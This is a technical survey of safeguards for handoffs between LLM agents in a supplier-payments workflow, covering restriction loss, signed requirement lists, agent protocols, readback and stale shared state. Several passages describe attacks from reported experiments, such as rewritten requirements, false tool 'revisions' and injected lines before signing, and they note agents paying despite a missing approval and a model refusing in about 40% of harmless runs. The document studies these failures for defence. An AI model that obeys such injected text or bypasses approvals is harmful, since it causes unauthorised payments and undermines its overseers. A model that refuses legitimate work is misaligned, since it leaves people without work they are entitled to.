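The line "possible fraud: finance staff only" restricts how the next agent may use a fact. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how well such restrictions survive a handoff. They wrote 36 short scenarios, none involving an attacker, from seven fields, including personnel, customer support and medical administration. Each scenario contains facts the next agent needs, a sensitive detail it does not need, and restrictions such as "for the coordinator only" or "do not include in the final report".

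A judge model gave each restriction and fact in the resulting handoff a score of 1 if it was intact, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent. People also labelled 100 of the items, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 92. The table compares free-text handoffs with handoffs of at most 25 words.

| Model | Restrictions, free text | Restrictions, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|
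| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The paper's abstract summarizes this as a fall from about 0.80 to 0.57. That is close to the DeepSeek result but understates how well the other two models did without a word limit. With a 25-word limit, the three models entirely dropped 25% to 39% of the restrictions but none of the facts. A larger model, unnamed in the paper, scored 0.53 for restrictions and 0.98 for facts.

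Some kinds of restriction scored much lower than others. At 25 words, limits on the audience scored about 0.81 with both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek. Hedges such as "not confirmed" scored 0.48 with GPT-5-mini and 0.38 with DeepSeek, and remarks about who a piece of information came from scored 0.29 and 0.08. Hedges matter most for the payments system, because "not yet confirmed with the supplier" is a hedge. The scores for hedges and remarks about sources are rough, because they rest on 14 and 10 examples.

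The team invented the scenarios itself, so it repeated the measurement on 493 recorded agent runs from another group's dataset. The losses were larger there. Restrictions scored 0.47 in free text and 0.28 in compressed text, while facts stayed at 0.95 or above. Those runs are also partly synthetic and come from single agents, so nobody knows how large the loss is in real multi-agent systems.

A typed format, with separate named fields for facts and restrictions, didn't reliably keep more of them than free text. In the team's own scenarios, it beat free text with DeepSeek but did worse with the other two models. A simple template with fixed sections beat the typed format with all three models, and also on the outside dataset, where the template scored 0.79, the typed format 0.73 and free text 0.47. Whether the upstream text labelled a restriction as context or as an instruction also made little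 difference. So a designer can't assume that a field called "restrictions" will contain them.

### How explicit a restriction has to be

In a second set of tests, the sensitive detail always reached the next agent, and only the wording of the restriction varied. The agent then wrote a text for an audience that should not learn the detail. The table shows how many of 48 texts revealed it.

| Restriction in the record | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
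|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" the detail | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| The detail "is confidential" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose" the detail | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The particular detail leaked in 73%, 50% and 38% of cases when the instruction was "use discretion", but in less than 15% with any wording that referred to disclosing it. These figures count only exact phrases and listed synonyms. When a judge model also counted paraphrases and hints, the rates for "use discretion" rose to 92%, 75% and 65%, and the highest rate for the more explicit wordings rose to 21%. The order of the wordings stayed much the same. "Handle the packaging supplier with care" would therefore protect the company far less than "Do not tell the supplier that we suspect fraud".

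Leaks can happen even without a handoff. As a control, Wang and colleagues gave a single agent the whole transcript, including the full restrictions. It still leaked in 20 of 48 cases with GPT-5-mini and 11 of 48 with DeepSeek. In the matching handoffs with an explicit restriction, there were two leaks with GPT-5-mini and one with DeepSeek. An agent can miss a restriction in a long conversation that it would have followed in a short, clear record. This qualifies the advice to avoid handoffs, because a well-written record can be safer than the full history.

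The team also tested a list of permitted audiences. Each fact had a field naming who could learn it, and the agent had instructions to mention a fact only to those people. When the lists were correct, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked in none of 48 cases and Qwen3-32B in four. The researchers then damaged the lists:

| Audience list | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
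| 5% of entries wrong | 2 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| 30% of entries wrong | 11 of 48 | 15 of 48 |
| Field name misspelled | 23 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Permissions reversed | 44 of 48 | 38 of 48 |

A reversed list was about as bad as no restriction. A misspelled field name caused leaks in up to half the cases because a model had to interpret the list. In the payments system, the harness would reject the misspelled field before it reached the payment agent, but it would accept a reversed list because it is well formed.

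The correct lists came from the researchers' notes on each scenario, and the experiment does not show that a model could produce them. The lists were also no safer than records that stated the restriction in a clear sentence, which leaked in none, one and one of 48 cases in the same test. The advantage of a list is that code can enforce it. The harness can remove "possible fraud" from anything the payment agent drafts for a supplier, or withhold the detail from the agent that writes to suppliers.

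Withholding the detail is the safer option. When the researchers deleted the forbidden phrases from the handoffs, none of the exact phrases appeared in the 288 texts for each model, but some texts still gave the secret away. One left out that a person had lost their job but asked readers not to share the person's "employment status". Two outside annotators agreed that 10 of 130 sampled texts leaked a secret.

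### Signing requirements and checking them in code

A restriction on an action is easier to check than one on words, because code can compare the action with the rule. Chen and colleagues tested a procedure that combines this check with a signature. In each of their invented tasks, a lead agent reads a request with two mandatory requirements, several preferences and a withdrawn draft that looks like a rule. Two workers each propose part of the decision, and a final agent merges the proposals. The procedure has five steps:

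1. The lead agent copies each mandatory requirement word for word and translates it into a condition that code can evaluate.
2. The harness discards any item whose quotation doesn't appear in the request or whose condition is malformed.
3. The harness puts the list into a standard form and signs it with a key that no model ever sees.
4. When the list arrives, the harness checks the signature and stops the task if anything has changed.
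5. Code tests the final decision against every condition. If the decision breaks one, the merging agent may correct it once. If it is still wrong, the system refuses to act.

In the payments system, an item on the list would consist of the quotation "Pay nothing until I approve it" and the condition "if paid = 1, then approved = 1".

The experimenters compared this with a structured list of requirements that nothing checked. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, the share of runs in which a decision went through despite violating a requirement fell from 69.4% to 9.0%, averaged across three attacks. When an intermediary rewrote a requirement, unsafe decisions fell from 91.7% to zero, which follows from how signatures work. They fell from 64.6% to 14.6% when a tool returned a false "revision" of the requirement, and from 52.1% to 12.5% when a note told the merging agent to treat the requirement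 as advisory. In these last two cases, the signed list was genuine, so the protection came from checking the decision.

Checking alone did little to protect against rewritten rules. When the list was unsigned, the code enforced whatever rule it received, and the system made an unsafe decision in 79.2% of runs.

Code was also a better checker than a model. Chen and colleagues gave both the same lists of conditions and the same 61 decisions that violated a requirement. Code caught 78.7% of the violations and the model caught 59.0%. The code missed the rest because it could test only the listed conditions, and some lists were wrong. On 28 correct decisions, the code's false-alarm rate was about 43 percentage points lower than the model's. The comparison used one prompt for the model, and a stronger model or prompt might narrow the gap.

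### Where the signed list does worse

The results for two other models are less favourable. The table shows the share of runs with an unsafe decision, and the last column shows the share with a correct decision when there was no attack.

| Model | Format | Unsafe, no attack | Unsafe, rewritten in transit | Unsafe, false line before signing | Correct, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Structured | 56.2% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 43.8% |
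| Qwen3-8B | Signed | 14.6% | 0% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Structured | 2.8% | 83.3% | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Signed | 11.1% | 0% | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | Structured | 8.3% | 100% | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| gemma-4-12b | Signed | 16.7% | 0% | 97.2% | 77.8% |

Without an attacker, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b made unsafe decisions slightly more often with the signed list. The difference was three of 36 tasks for each model, and the experimenters did not test whether it could be due to chance. A plausible explanation is that these models already rarely violated requirements, and the code enforced conditions that the lead agent had translated incorrectly.

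Both models also completed fewer tasks correctly. In eight of 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable list, partly because of how it formatted its output. Qwen3-8B completed as many tasks as before, but its safety improved mostly because it refused to act, which it did in 39.6% of runs without an attack. For a payments team, a refusal leaves a draft waiting for the finance employee. That is better than an unauthorized payment, but suppliers go unpaid if it happens too often.

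The most serious weakness is in the first step. The experimenters added one false line, such as one withdrawing a requirement, to the request before the lead agent read it. The quotation check accepted this line because it appeared in the text that the lead agent received. The harness then signed the wrong list, and later components verified it. In this test, every unsafe decision with a signed list came from a list that was already wrong when the harness signed it. In the payments system, the false line could be in an invoice that the employee pastes into the request.

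Chen and colleagues propose eight checks between extraction and signing. The most effective one searches the user's text for words such as "must" and "never" and refuses to sign if the list doesn't cover a sentence that contains one. Six of the checks, applied together to the recorded runs, stopped every unsafe decision that the false line had caused. They also refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of harmless requests with the three models, although many of those runs would have failed or ended in an unsafe decision without the checks. The researchers call these results a best case because they took some of the word lists from the attack texts and no attacker tried to get around the checks.

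For high-stakes work, they recommend either extracting requirements only from text that demonstrably comes from the user or having the user confirm the list before the harness signs it. They did not test user confirmation. In the payments system, the reviewed template serves the same purpose for weekly requests, so the employee would have to confirm only rules missing from the template.

Every task in this experiment had three settings and two requirements that a short formula could express. The procedure therefore suits approvals, limits and deadlines, but most judgements need another safeguard, because no short formula can express an instruction like "Do not annoy our long-standing suppliers".

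### What agent protocols sign

Teams that connect agents from several companies usually rely on a shared protocol. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to *A2ABreak* (2026). Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes its skills and how to connect to it.

The provider may sign this card, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an unsigned card still conforms to the standard. It adds that a task request carries the message and the required credentials, but not the instructions under which the requesting agent acts. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) notes that even a correctly signed card can contain deceptive claims about what the agent can do.

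Chen and colleagues report that A2A has no integrity fields for the messages and results that agents exchange. An encrypted connection protects a message only until the next stop. If the preparation agent's record passes through a queue or a summarizing service, the payment agent can't tell from the protocol whether the record has changed on the way. Chen and colleagues suggest a small extension to A2A that adds a signed list of requirements, in the standard form the protocol already uses for signed cards.

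The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes further by using signed mandates, which are credentials for a purchase, but these cover the transaction and not the decision behind it. Chen and colleagues cite an attack in which text in a product description led a shopping agent to buy something the user had not intended, under a valid mandate. In the payments system, a signed payment order would prove which account the company had agreed to pay, but not that anyone had confirmed the account with the supplier.

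### Which format suits which assumption

Each kind of safety assumption needs a different format, because code can check a different part of each.

| Kind | Suitable format | What code can check | What still needs a person or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The user's exact words with a condition that code can evaluate, kept outside the agents' messages | Whether the proposed action meets the condition | Whether the condition says what the user meant |
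| Verification status | A compulsory status attached to the fact, from a short list of values | Whether every account has a status and who last changed it | Whether someone really made the call |
| Division of duty | Separate fields for the result, the scope and whether the search finished | Whether the scope is as wide as the receiver requires | Whether the agent searched carefully |
| Fact about the environment | The expected value in the record, with the actual value from the tool | Whether the two match just before the action | Which environment the plan should use |
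| Restriction on who may learn something | A list of permitted audiences attached to the fact, plus an explicit sentence | Whether the recipient is on the list | Whether the list is right, and whether a text hints at the secret |

Free text is still useful in the record, because the finance employee may need to know the reason for a suspicion, or about an oddity that fits none of the fields. But no safety assumption should depend on free text alone, and any restriction in it should name the action it forbids.

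Signatures are worth the effort when a record passes through a component that could alter it, such as another company's agent or a shared queue. Inside the payments system, the harness already keeps the approval rule where no agent can change it, so signing every internal record would add little. The supplier's account status, however, passes through the preparation agent with the batch. The harness can protect the status by storing it with the batch's fingerprint and having the payment tool read it from that stored record.

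## Confirming that the receiver has understood

A payment agent can receive a record in which every field is valid and still take "complete" as permission to pay. A log can prove that the record arrived, but it can't show whether the agent understood it, because that depends on what the agent would do next.

### How people check understanding

Speakers have the same problem. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) analyses a conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. "Have a car?" she replies. He says "yeah", and she answers "no". Alan has managed to ask his question only once she answers, because until then he had no evidence that she had understood it. Clark and Brennan call the process of establishing that the listener has understood "grounding". A contribution to a conversation is complete only after two phases. In the presentation phase,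 one person says something, and in the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it.

They distinguish four states that a listener can be in. The table applies them to the payment agent.

| State of the listener | The same state in the payment agent | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Has not noticed the remark | The record never entered its context | – |
| Has noticed that someone spoke | Something arrived, but cut short or garbled | A delivery receipt |
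| Has heard the words correctly | The full text is in its context | An exact repetition |
| Has understood what the speaker meant | It would hold the batch until the approval arrives | An answer that depends on the rule |

Understanding is never perfect, so people aim for a level "sufficient for current purposes". They look for positive evidence of it, such as an "uh huh", a reply that fits, or continued attention, rather than relying on the absence of a complaint. The preparation agent cannot watch the payment agent read, so it has to ask for evidence.

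The purpose also determines which kind of evidence people use. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number the operator gave them word for word more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit would have made it useless. To show that they know which person or object a speaker means, listeners often offer a different description. For example, when one speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park", the other asks whether he means Joe Wright. Two people can also have different standards for what counts as understanding. A father teaching his five-year-old to work a machine may keep testing him long after the child thinks he has understood. In the payments system, the company bears the loss, so it should set the standard. An "understood" from the payment agent is enough for a remark about layout but not for the approval rule.

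### Readback in air traffic control and medicine

Some professions require this evidence. When an air traffic controller clears a flight to a new altitude, the pilot repeats the altitude and the flight's call sign, and the controller listens for mistakes and corrects them. This procedure, known as readback, depends on both people, because a controller who does not listen will miss the pilot's mistakes.

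Hospital doctors use a looser version when they hand over patients at the end of a shift. The I-PASS scheme has five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last part, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

The best-known evidence for the scheme is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a study of doctors in training at nine hospitals. The researchers recorded errors on children's wards for six months, introduced the program over the next six, and recorded errors again for six months at the same time of year. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from medical care fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Injuries that better communication could not have prevented stayed about the same,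 at 3.0 and 2.8, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no control group, so it cannot show that the program caused the improvement. The nurses who collected the data knew whether the program had started, although the two doctors who classified each incident did not. Readback was also only one part of the program, which included a written template, a two-hour workshop, role-play, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so its separate effect is unknown. Readback became more common at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Medication errors, about half of the total before the program, barely changed.

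*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2023), by Starmer, Spector and colleagues, describes a later, larger study. It covered 32 hospitals, including wards for adults, and the I-PASS team gave them much less money and administrative help than in 2014, according to Harvard Medical School's *Improved hospital handoffs cut adverse events almost half*. Major handoff-related events fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per person-year and minor ones from 17.5 to 9.3, ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) reports. These counts are weaker evidence than those from 2014 because they come from surveys of doctors in training, with a response rate of 58.6%.

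Better handoffs don't always lead to measurably better outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine parts of the handoff were still notably better after 18 months, but that readmissions had not changed significantly.

### Why no number of acknowledgments gives certainty

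A readback can also get lost or be misunderstood, but if every confirmation needed its own confirmation, no conversation would end. Clark and Brennan explain that people avoid this by settling for enough evidence of understanding, and a fitting next step counts as evidence without a separate reply. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved that two parties can never reach complete certainty about each other over a channel that can lose messages.

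Their proof distinguishes levels of knowledge in a group. Let E mean that everyone in the group knows a fact, E² that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A fact is common knowledge, C, if all these levels hold at once:

C = E and E² and E³ and …

A puzzle shows why the higher levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both therefore know that at least one forehead is muddy. Their father announces this fact and then asks, several times, whether either of them can prove that they are muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was the muddy one, so she must be muddy too. Bob reasons in the same way, and both say yes the second time. Without the announcement, they would never have worked it out. They already knew what their father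 told them, but because they heard it together, each learned that the other knew it, which they would not have learned if he had told them privately.

Now suppose that a company buys a machine with two payments from two ledgers, each with its own payment agent. Both payments must go out at noon. If only one does, the seller keeps the money and cancels the order, so neither agent may pay unless it is certain that the other will. They have no plan until one of them proposes it, and they communicate through a queue that sometimes loses messages. On this day, every message arrives:

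1. Agent A writes "pay at noon". B now knows the plan. A does not know whether B received it, so A cannot pay.
2. B acknowledges the message. A now knows that B knows the plan. But B does not know whether the acknowledgment arrived, and it knows that A won't pay without one, so B cannot pay.
3. A acknowledges the acknowledgment. B now knows that its reply arrived. A does not know whether B has learned this, and B won't pay until it has, so A still cannot pay.

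Each message adds at most one level of knowledge, and common knowledge requires all of them. The proof that no finite number of messages is enough works by contradiction:

1. Assume that some number of delivered messages is enough, and let n be the smallest such number.
2. n is not zero, because without a message B never learns of the plan.
3. The agent that sends message n pays without knowing whether the message arrives.
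4. Either both agents pay or neither does, so the other agent must pay even if message n gets lost.
5. Then n − 1 messages are enough, which contradicts the choice of n.

So a procedure that never allows one payment without the other never allows any payment, even on a day when no messages are lost, because a message could have been lost.

The result applies only to knowledge that depends on messages. Two agents that can read the same clock can have common knowledge of the time, and Halpern and Moses note that a system can also build facts into its components before they start. A designer should therefore put the rule for what to do when a confirmation doesn't arrive into both agents' code or instructions, so they don't have to agree on it by message. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker forms of coordination that are often attainable, in which both parties act eventually or within a fixed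 time of each other.

### When the confirmation never arrives

Most handoffs do not require two agents to act together. The payment agent must receive the finance employee's approval before it pays the batch, but the employee can approve the batch without knowing whether the agent has received the approval. The designer can therefore decide what happens if a message gets lost, and the safe choice is for the agent to make no payment unless it has received the approval.

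| What fails to arrive | Safe default |
|---|---|
| The payment credential | The payment agent keeps the draft, and the harness alerts the finance employee before the due date |
| The payment agent's readback | The harness withholds the credential |
| The reply when the payment tool asks whether the approval still stands | The tool refuses the payment |
| The ledger's receipt | The payment agent looks up the batch number before trying again, and the ledger refuses to pay the same batch twice |

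The third row covers withdrawn approvals. The tool checks for approval just before it pays, so a lost message only stops the payment. If the harness instead sent a message only when the employee withdrew an approval, losing that message would let the payment go out.

Holding a payment can also do harm, because a supplier may go unpaid, so the first row includes an alert. For other systems, the safe default may be to act. For example, an agent that controls a cooling pump should probably keep the pump running if it loses contact.

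### Three kinds of readback for agents

A designer can ask the payment agent to repeat the record, to restate it in its own words, or to answer a question about what it would do.

| Form | Example | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | "Batch B-27, 12 invoices, fingerprint 9f3c" | Missing or altered text | An agent that copies a rule without applying it |
| Own words | "The batch is waiting for the user's go-ahead" | A term that the agent has misread | A phrase vague enough to fit both the right and the wrong reading |
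| Answer to a concrete question | "I would refuse any payment from B-27 until the finance employee approves it" | A rule that the agent has lost or treats as background | Cases that the question does not cover |

Exact repetition works well for account numbers and amounts, and code can compare the repeated value with the original. It is poor evidence that an agent has understood a rule, because a language model can repeat the rule without the rule affecting what it does next. A restatement in the agent's own words tests more, but a person or another model has to judge it. The restatement can also weaken the rule by changing "must" to "should", so the harness should discard it after the check and keep the original.

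For rules, the best question is "Which actions would you refuse now, and what would change that?" If the agent answers in fixed fields, code can do most of the comparison:

```
refuse now:         any payment from batch B-27
until:              approval of exactly this batch
who can approve:    the finance employee
allowed meanwhile:  keep the draft, ask for approval
also unresolved:    packaging supplier's account
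```

The harness should compare this answer with the finance employee's original message and the stored account statuses, not with the record that the preparation agent sent. Suppose the record contains only "submit this batch". The payment agent can repeat that perfectly, so comparing its answer with the record would reveal no error. But if the agent is asked what it would refuse and answers "nothing", comparing that answer with the employee's message reveals the missing rule. A readback can therefore catch an error made before the last handoff, but only if the harness still has the source.

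The wording of the question also matters, because a question like "You won't pay before the approval, will you?" contains its own answer. A follow-up about a changed situation is harder to answer by copying. An example is "The employee approves the batch, and then a thirteenth invoice arrives. May you pay?" The agent should answer that the larger batch needs a new approval.

The question must go to the instance that will act, shortly before it acts, because the harness may shorten the agent's history between the question and the action. If the answer is wrong, the harness can resend the employee's words and repeat the question once. After a second wrong answer, it should leave the draft in place and ask the employee. Each readback requires an extra model call, so a designer might require one before payments and changes to bank details but rely on format checks for other actions.

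Agents sometimes recognise that an approval is missing and act anyway, so the payment tool must still check the credential in code, even if the receiving agent's answer is perfect.

### Whether agents keep track of what other agents know

To decide what a handoff record should contain, the sender has to work out what the receiver already knows. Psychologists call the ability to represent other people's knowledge and beliefs theory of mind. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) tried to build a theory-of-mind test for agents from real failures. They took a public collection of 1,642 annotated runs of multi-agent systems and selected failures that the annotators had attributed to misalignment between agents. In one, a Spotify agent needed an access token, but the supervising agent was dealing with account passwords. The test question asks what the Spotify agent needs and what the supervising agent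 should provide.

Only 39 of the 242 failures they examined in full yielded a clear question of this kind, and 28 of those came from a single combination of framework and model. In many of the others, agents repeated their prompts, looped through the same questions or followed conflicting settings. The criteria were strict, so the share does not show how often agents misjudge each other. It does suggest that a better understanding of other agents would not fix many of the faults classed as "misalignment between agents".

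ToMAS cannot yet show how well agents perform. Ishfaq and Melo trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on the 39 questions, but they set the learning rate so low that the model hardly changed. The trained and untrained versions gave the same answers to 28 new questions, and each passed two. The scoring measured word overlap with a reference answer, which can be high even for a wrong answer.

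They also cite benchmarks that bear more directly on readback. In work that includes *LLM-Coordination* (2025), models correctly answered over 80% of questions about their environment but under 40% of questions that required working out what a partner knew. In *EnactToM* (2026), frontier models could report a partner's beliefs but scored 0% on hard tasks that required acting on them. These tests used games and simulated households, so the percentages won't carry over to office work. But the gap between reporting and acting is a reason to ask an agent what it would do and then check what it does.

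None of these benchmarks has one agent read a handoff back to another, and the hospital studies measured trained doctors under supervision. They don't show that readback reduces errors between language models, so a team should treat its benefit as untested until it has tried readback on its own system. The question may also remind the agent to be more careful, whether or not anyone checks the answer. To separate the two effects, the team would need to compare readback with a plain reminder.

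### Checks that nobody owns

Even if every agent passes its readback, the packaging supplier's account may still be unconfirmed because each agent left the call to a later stage. The finance employee, who sees a finished batch, may then assume that someone called before it reached approval.

*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a medical handoff as a transfer of patient information and accountability. In this case, the information moves from one agent to the next and the accountability does not. The record from the preparation agent already names the finance employee as owner of the call, but a name in a field does not show that the employee has seen it or agreed. The system therefore needs rules for passing on a job:

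- **One owner:** every open check has exactly one owner in the harness's list. At first, this is whoever found the problem.
- **Offer:** the owner offers the check to someone else, specifying what to do and by when ("call the packaging supplier on the number in our files by Wednesday").
- **Acceptance or refusal:** the receiver accepts by repeating what it will do, or refuses and gives a reason. Until the acceptance arrives, the sender remains the owner.
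- **Result:** the check stays open until the owner reports a result, and the payment tool refuses the batch in the meantime.

Requiring the receiver to accept a job reveals early on if it cannot do it. If the records agent offers a phone call to the payment agent, the payment agent should refuse because it has no telephone. Since a language model may agree to things it cannot do, the harness should also check that the receiver has the tools for the job, and reject the acceptance if it does not. The records agent then offers the call to the finance employee, who can accept it or name a colleague. If nobody has accepted by Tuesday, the harness alerts the employee's manager.

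An acceptance message can get lost. The employee then believes that the call is hers, while the harness still lists the records agent as the owner, and that agent offers the job again. At worst, two people telephone the supplier to check, which is much safer than nobody calling. Shared ownership of a payment would be dangerous, because both owners could pay the same invoice, so the right to pay should exist only as a credential that the payment tool accepts once.

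## Keeping shared state current

The harness's list of open checks is shared state, like the account statuses, the approvals and the notes in the shared folder. Each agent works from the copy that entered its context when it opened a file, and that copy does not update when the file changes. Two agents that opened the same file an hour apart may therefore have different versions, with no sign of the difference in either context.

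Processors that share memory follow fixed rules about when one processor's changes become visible to the others, and in what order. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) noted that the shared memory of agents had no such rules. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a later survey, reports a first formal attempt at them and adds that agents writing at the same time run into the classic faults of replicated data. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four failures: information leaks to agents not allowed to see it, outdated facts spread, contradictions persist, and the origin of a fact gets lost. Database engineers have remedies for several of these failures, though each remedy adds delay or blocks some work.

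### An agent acts on an old copy

- **Monday, 9:00:** The preparation agent reads the supplier file, which lists the packaging supplier's old account.
- **9:40:** The finance employee telephones the supplier, confirms the new account and enters it in the file.
- **10:15:** The preparation agent builds the batch from its context, with the old account.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) tested how often agents make this mistake. The researchers altered a fact in a set of files, waited until the agent had read it, and then restored the original, so an agent that relied on its first reading would answer wrongly. The table shows how many of 40 questions each model answered correctly.

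| Help for the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 | 1.56 million |
| Alert that a file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
| Required look at the changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
| Automatic repair of the context (Concord) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |

The alert helped only if the agent then read the file again. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of 18 cases when it did and in 6 of 22 when it did not. Concord, the researchers' own system, links each passage in the context to its source. When the source changes, Concord updates the passage if the difference is small. If the difference is larger, it removes the passage and makes the agent read the file again. Concord's perfect scores come from a small, artificial test with local files, and the prototype detects only changes made through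 one editing tool.

Concord also doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions based on the old text. In the payments system, it would correct the account number in the preparation agent's context but not in a batch that the agent had already built. Version numbers can catch the outdated batch. Each supplier's entry gets a number that rises with every change, the batch includes the version numbers of the entries used to build it, and the payment tool compares them with the current ones. If a number has changed, the preparation agent has to rebuild the batch and the employee has to approve it again. Numbering each entry instead of the whole file keeps a correction to one supplier's address from blocking payments to the others.

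### Two agents overwrite each other

- **9:00:** The records agent and the preparation agent both open version 3 of the batch's status file.
- **9:05:** The records agent adds "packaging supplier: UNCONFIRMED" and saves the file.
- **9:10:** The preparation agent adds a due date to its own copy and saves that. The mark is gone, and neither agent gets an error message.

In a small test in *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to the same entry at once, and work silently disappeared in all 20 trials. Agents can prevent this with a conditional write, in which the server saves the file only if it is still at version 3. The preparation agent's save would fail, and the agent would have to read version 4 and add the due date to that. Web servers have offered conditional writes since 1999.

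Conditional writes prevented every such overwrite in Khan's stress test, and the ordinary databases PostgreSQL and Redis did as well as the purpose-built S-Bus. But the test deliberately made agents compete for the same entries, and the servers rejected 427,308 of 472,750 attempts to save. With language-model agents, each rejection means at least one more model call to redo the work.

An agent's save to one file can also depend on another file that has since changed. The S-Bus server logs which files each agent requests and rejects a save if any of them has a newer version. In one planning test, 590 of 639 saves relied on outdated material without this check, compared with none of 638 with it. The log has gaps, because an agent can use text already in its context without requesting it again. Within a single step, the server logged only 26.1% of the agents' references to shared data. Keeping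 the log for a whole session covers more, but Khan estimates that it still misses over 30% of the material the agents used.

Preserving every write can even do harm. When several agents wrote one document together, the check kept every contribution, including incompatible ones, so all the resulting documents contradicted themselves, compared with 85.6% without the check. It is safer to limit who may write each entry, as the assumption register does for the "unconfirmed" marks.

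### The user withdraws approval between the check and the payment

- **Tuesday, 14:00:00:** The payment tool asks whether the approval for batch B-27 still stands. It does.
- **14:00:01:** The finance employee withdraws it.
- **14:00:02:** The tool submits the batch.

Security engineers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use fault when a system acts on something that may have changed since it was checked. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this fault in 66 tasks from a benchmark of banking, travel and office work. In 56 of them, one step read something that a later step assumed was unchanged. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same fault in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change after the agent plans a click and before it makes it.

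Two of the three remedies that Lilienthal and Hong tried did little. Rewriting the user's prompt lowered the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and an automatic detector found only 14% of the vulnerable sequences their agent planned. The third remedy combined the check and the action into one tool. This shortened the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, mainly because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call.

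Even if the gap between checking an approval and making the payment is short, the approval can be withdrawn during it. To close the gap, the system must do both in one indivisible step, which is difficult if the approvals and the ledger are in separate systems. The harness can instead check the approval and mark it "used" in one step, just before it releases the batch. A withdrawal that arrives before this step blocks the payment, while a later one gets the reply "too late", so the employee knows to recall the money. This requires an extra lookup for every payment, and no payments can be made while the approval store is unreachable.

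### An agent reads an exception as a general rule

- **3 March:** The packaging supplier's telephones are down. The finance employee allows the payment of invoice 118 without the usual confirmation call.
- **4 March:** An agent writes in the shared folder: "Packaging supplier can be paid without a call."
- **9 June:** An invoice arrives with another new account. The records agent finds the note and does not mark the account "unconfirmed".

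The exception in the note needs a scope and an expiry date, such as "invoice 118 only, until 7 March". A version number would not help, because nobody has changed the note since March. Code must check the scope and expiry date before the records agent can rely on the exception, since an agent that reads an expired exception may still treat it as a precedent. A short expiry will delay some valid payments while employees grant the exception again, but a long one gives a fraudster more time.

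### When the record cannot settle the matter

Each remedy adds something to the stored record, such as a version or an expiry date. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) explains when such an addition is unavoidable. An agent that sees only the record can always act correctly if, for every possible record, some action is right in every situation that could have produced it. If two situations produce the same record but share no right action, the agent can't act correctly in both unless something is added to the record to distinguish them.

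Suppose batch B-27 is due today and the record reads "approved". In case A, the approval stands, so the payment agent should pay, because holding the batch would leave suppliers unpaid. In case B, the employee withdrew the approval by telephone and nobody recorded it, so the agent should hold the batch. The agent sees the same text in both cases and therefore pays with the same probability, p. If the two cases are equally likely:

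error in case A = 1 − p

error in case B = p

average error = ½(1 − p) + ½p = ½

The p cancels out, so the error rate is one half whether the agent always pays, never pays, chooses at random or reasons at length. If an agent can't distinguish between k equally likely situations that each need a different action, its best possible success rate is 1/k. Asking other agents doesn't help if none of them knows about the telephone call. Adding a "withdrawn: yes or no" field solves the problem if someone keeps it current.

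In practice, the cases are rarely equally likely. If the employee withdraws one approval in a hundred, an agent that always pays is wrong 1% of the time. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it has little bearing on average performance. It also does not apply if the batch isn't due until Friday, because holding it today is then acceptable in both cases.

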